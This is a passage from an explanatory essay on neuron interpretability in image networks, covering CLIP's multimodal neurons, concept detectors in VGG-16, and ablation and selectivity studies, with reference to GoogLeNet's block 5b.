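If two images give the same value for every neuron, they also give the same value for every direction, because a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. So in an ordinary network, a direction that responds only to pelicans among photographs will also respond to some images that look nothing like pelicans. Any meaning researchers find in such a network's neurons or directions holds for ordinary photographs, not for all possible images.

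### Training on captions

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from internet images paired with captions instead of labels from a fixed list of classes. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, mainly in a version based on an enlarged ResNet-50.

Neuron 244 of that layer responds to photographs of spiders and people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". The researchers compare it with GoogLeNet's neuron 483, a person detector that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

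The researchers looked more closely at another neuron, which responds strongly to photographs, effigies and caricatures of Donald Trump, and to his slogans, such as those on campaign hats. To see how it behaves over its whole range, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

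The neuron also responds, more weakly, to people who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, while photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. push its value before the ReLU well below zero. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of such neurons as representing a topic, to which related people and things belong to different degrees, though by a strict standard a response to Pence is a false alarm. They also point out that their plots show precision but not recall, because an image of Trump that failed to activate the neuron would be lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

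A neuron's strong and moderate responses can differ more than this. For a neuron that responds to part of Africa, the images that triggered the strongest responses showed flags, country names and other national symbols. Moderate responses, which are far more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed what the neuron usually responds to.

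The researchers classified a random sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They considered 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. They judged the neurons themselves, as Olah and his colleagues had done for 5b, but used more evidence: optimized pictures, top photographs, and the English words that activated each neuron most when shown as images.

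Some polysemantic neurons are hard to classify as having either many facets or many meanings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first few letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the ideas overlap in one superficial facet and then diverge, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. If 5b has similar neurons, their top photographs could look unrelated even though a visual resemblance first linked the subjects.

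Because a typical neuron in this layer has many facets, the researchers developed a way to steer the optimized picture towards a theme, such as faces or text:

F = f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in an earlier layer, and f is the calculation from that layer to the chosen neuron. ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the bracket estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the neuron, much as PURE does. The weights w come from a simple classifier trained to recognise the theme in the earlier layer. The program therefore favours images that activate the neuron through features that fit the theme, and it can make a separate picture for each facet.

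The researchers found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined, but they found it difficult to make feature visualization work on the largest ones, for reasons that remain unclear. This is the clearest example so far of late neurons that keep a meaning while the method for drawing them fails.

5b's neurons may not have meanings of the same kind. In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht points out that CLIP must map images to high-level ideas to succeed at its training task. GoogLeNet only has to separate 1,000 classes, and that task doesn't reward connecting a photograph of a spider with a drawing of one or the word "spider". This difference may also explain why the networks trained on captioned images stood out in the comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues.

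CLIP doesn't have a neuron for everything it can recognise. It represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, reports that CLIP can often identify photographs from San Francisco, but that the team found no San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". The team suspected that the information lies in a direction or in some more complicated structure.

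Single neurons still carry a good deal of the layer's information. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the ImageNet classes that used an average of only three CLIP neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of images, which is poor for a modern classifier but good for so few neurons.

The researchers also used the neurons' responses to text to predict classification mistakes. One neuron responds to rubbish bins and to words such as "trash" and "garbage". When they wrote "trash" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier built on CLIP labelled about 95% of them "waste container". The neuron also responds to necklaces, so a neuron can have a predictable effect on the output without having a single meaning.

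### More object detectors towards the end

If depth alone made neurons lose their meaning, neurons in other deep classifiers should lose it too. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* counts concept detectors in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained here on 365 kinds of scene. The last convolutional layer has detectors for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. Two layers earlier, the numbers are 28 and 25. One neuron in the last layer locates aeroplanes, and a threshold on its activation separates the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

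An earlier block of GoogLeNet may be a better counterpart than 5b to VGG-16's last convolutional layer, because three fully connected layers follow that layer, while only averaging and one weighted sum follow 5b.

The pattern is different in a network that generates images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also examines one with 15 convolutional layers that turns random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. The fifth layer, not the last, has the most detectors for objects and parts. A generator's last layers are closest to the pixels, so they deal with fine detail, as a classifier's first layers do. A neuron's depth therefore seems to matter less than the kind of information the network needs at that point.

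### Removing neurons

Images can show what activates a neuron, but not whether the network uses the neuron. One way to test this is to set the neuron's output to zero for every image and measure how much worse the network performs.

In VGG-16, Bau and his co-workers removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal reduced accuracy on a given class. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. They then removed larger groups without retraining the network. The accuracy in the middle column weights ski resorts and all other scenes equally, so guessing gives 50%.

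| Neurons removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Much of the evidence for each class evidently passes through a small group of neurons.

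The researchers chose the 20 neurons by the damage they caused, so the experiment doesn't show that single neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. After a random rotation of the layer, some directions would also cause more damage than others, and the researchers don't report how much damage the 20 most damaging directions would do. The meanings of the four ski-resort neurons make the result more convincing, since people would also look for snow and mountains to recognize a ski resort.

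Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each neuron's class selectivity with the same ratio of mean activations that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. The ratio is 0 if a neuron's average activation is the same for all classes and 1 if only one class activates it. They then removed one neuron at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images increased.

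In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons was also no more harmful than removing others. The researchers report these relationships rather than the accuracy lost per neuron. They warn that visualizing single neurons may mislead people about how a network works.

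In both the CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50, neurons in later layers were more selective for a class, so these results don't suggest that class information fades from single neurons with depth. However, the more selective neurons were no more important than the rest.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removal can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. It tests only how a finished network copes without a neuron that was present throughout training. If several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, even when the job is essential. They therefore removed no neurons, and instead added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes class selectivity:

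loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, on a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, the neurons had an average selectivity of 0.35 and the network's accuracy was 51.6%. A selectivity of 0.35 means that the class that activates a neuron most does so about twice as strongly as the other classes do on average, so even these neurons were far from single-class detectors. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

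Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single neurons to combinations of them. For each layer, they searched for the weighted combination with the highest class selectivity. Across the whole network, the best combinations became less selective as the penalty increased, so the training had suppressed selectivity rather than moved it. But in the last two convolutional layers, the best combination was about equally selective whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output protects these layers.

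This part of their study is the most relevant to 5b, which also lies just before the output. The penalty could make single neurons less selective without removing that information from the layer.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different kinds of damage. If a network with 365 equally common classes stopped recognizing one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. A neuron could therefore be essential for recognizing ski resorts but look unimportant in an average over all classes. Removing the 20 ski-resort neurons reduced overall accuracy by 0.7 points, more than losing one class could explain, so those neurons must also have helped with other scenes.

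According to Leavitt and Morcos, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing class-selective neurons reduces accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class a neuron prefers. Accuracy for other classes often rises enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Averaging can't explain the CIFAR-10 result as easily, because each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the images. But the network's later layers have 512 neurons, so many of them may have the same function. Bau and his co-workers partly avoided this problem by removing 20 neurons at once.

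The definition of a selective neuron also differs between studies. Suppose a tree detector has a mean activation of 1 for half of all scene classes and 0 for the rest. Its class selectivity compares the highest class mean, 1, with the average of the others, about 0.5, so it is only about 0.33, even though "tree" describes the neuron perfectly. In VGG-16, neurons that were important to many classes matched concepts best, while neurons important to only one class or none were harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results may not apply to feature selectivity.

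A network can rely on selective neurons even if it didn't have to learn them. Bau and his co-workers showed that a trained VGG-16 uses its detectors for snow and trees. Leavitt and Morcos showed that other networks can learn to classify as well, or better, with less selective neurons. These findings are compatible, but the second conflicts with the stronger claim that an accurate network must have class-selective neurons.

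None of these researchers removed neurons from 5b, where removing one would only take its term out of each logit. Morcos and colleagues found that small digit-recognition networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the dropout rate. GoogLeNet was trained with 40% dropout on the output of 5b, so by analogy it should lose little accuracy with about 400 of the block's 1,024 neurons removed. Removing just one would probably leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, whether that neuron responded only to pelicans or to ten unrelated things.
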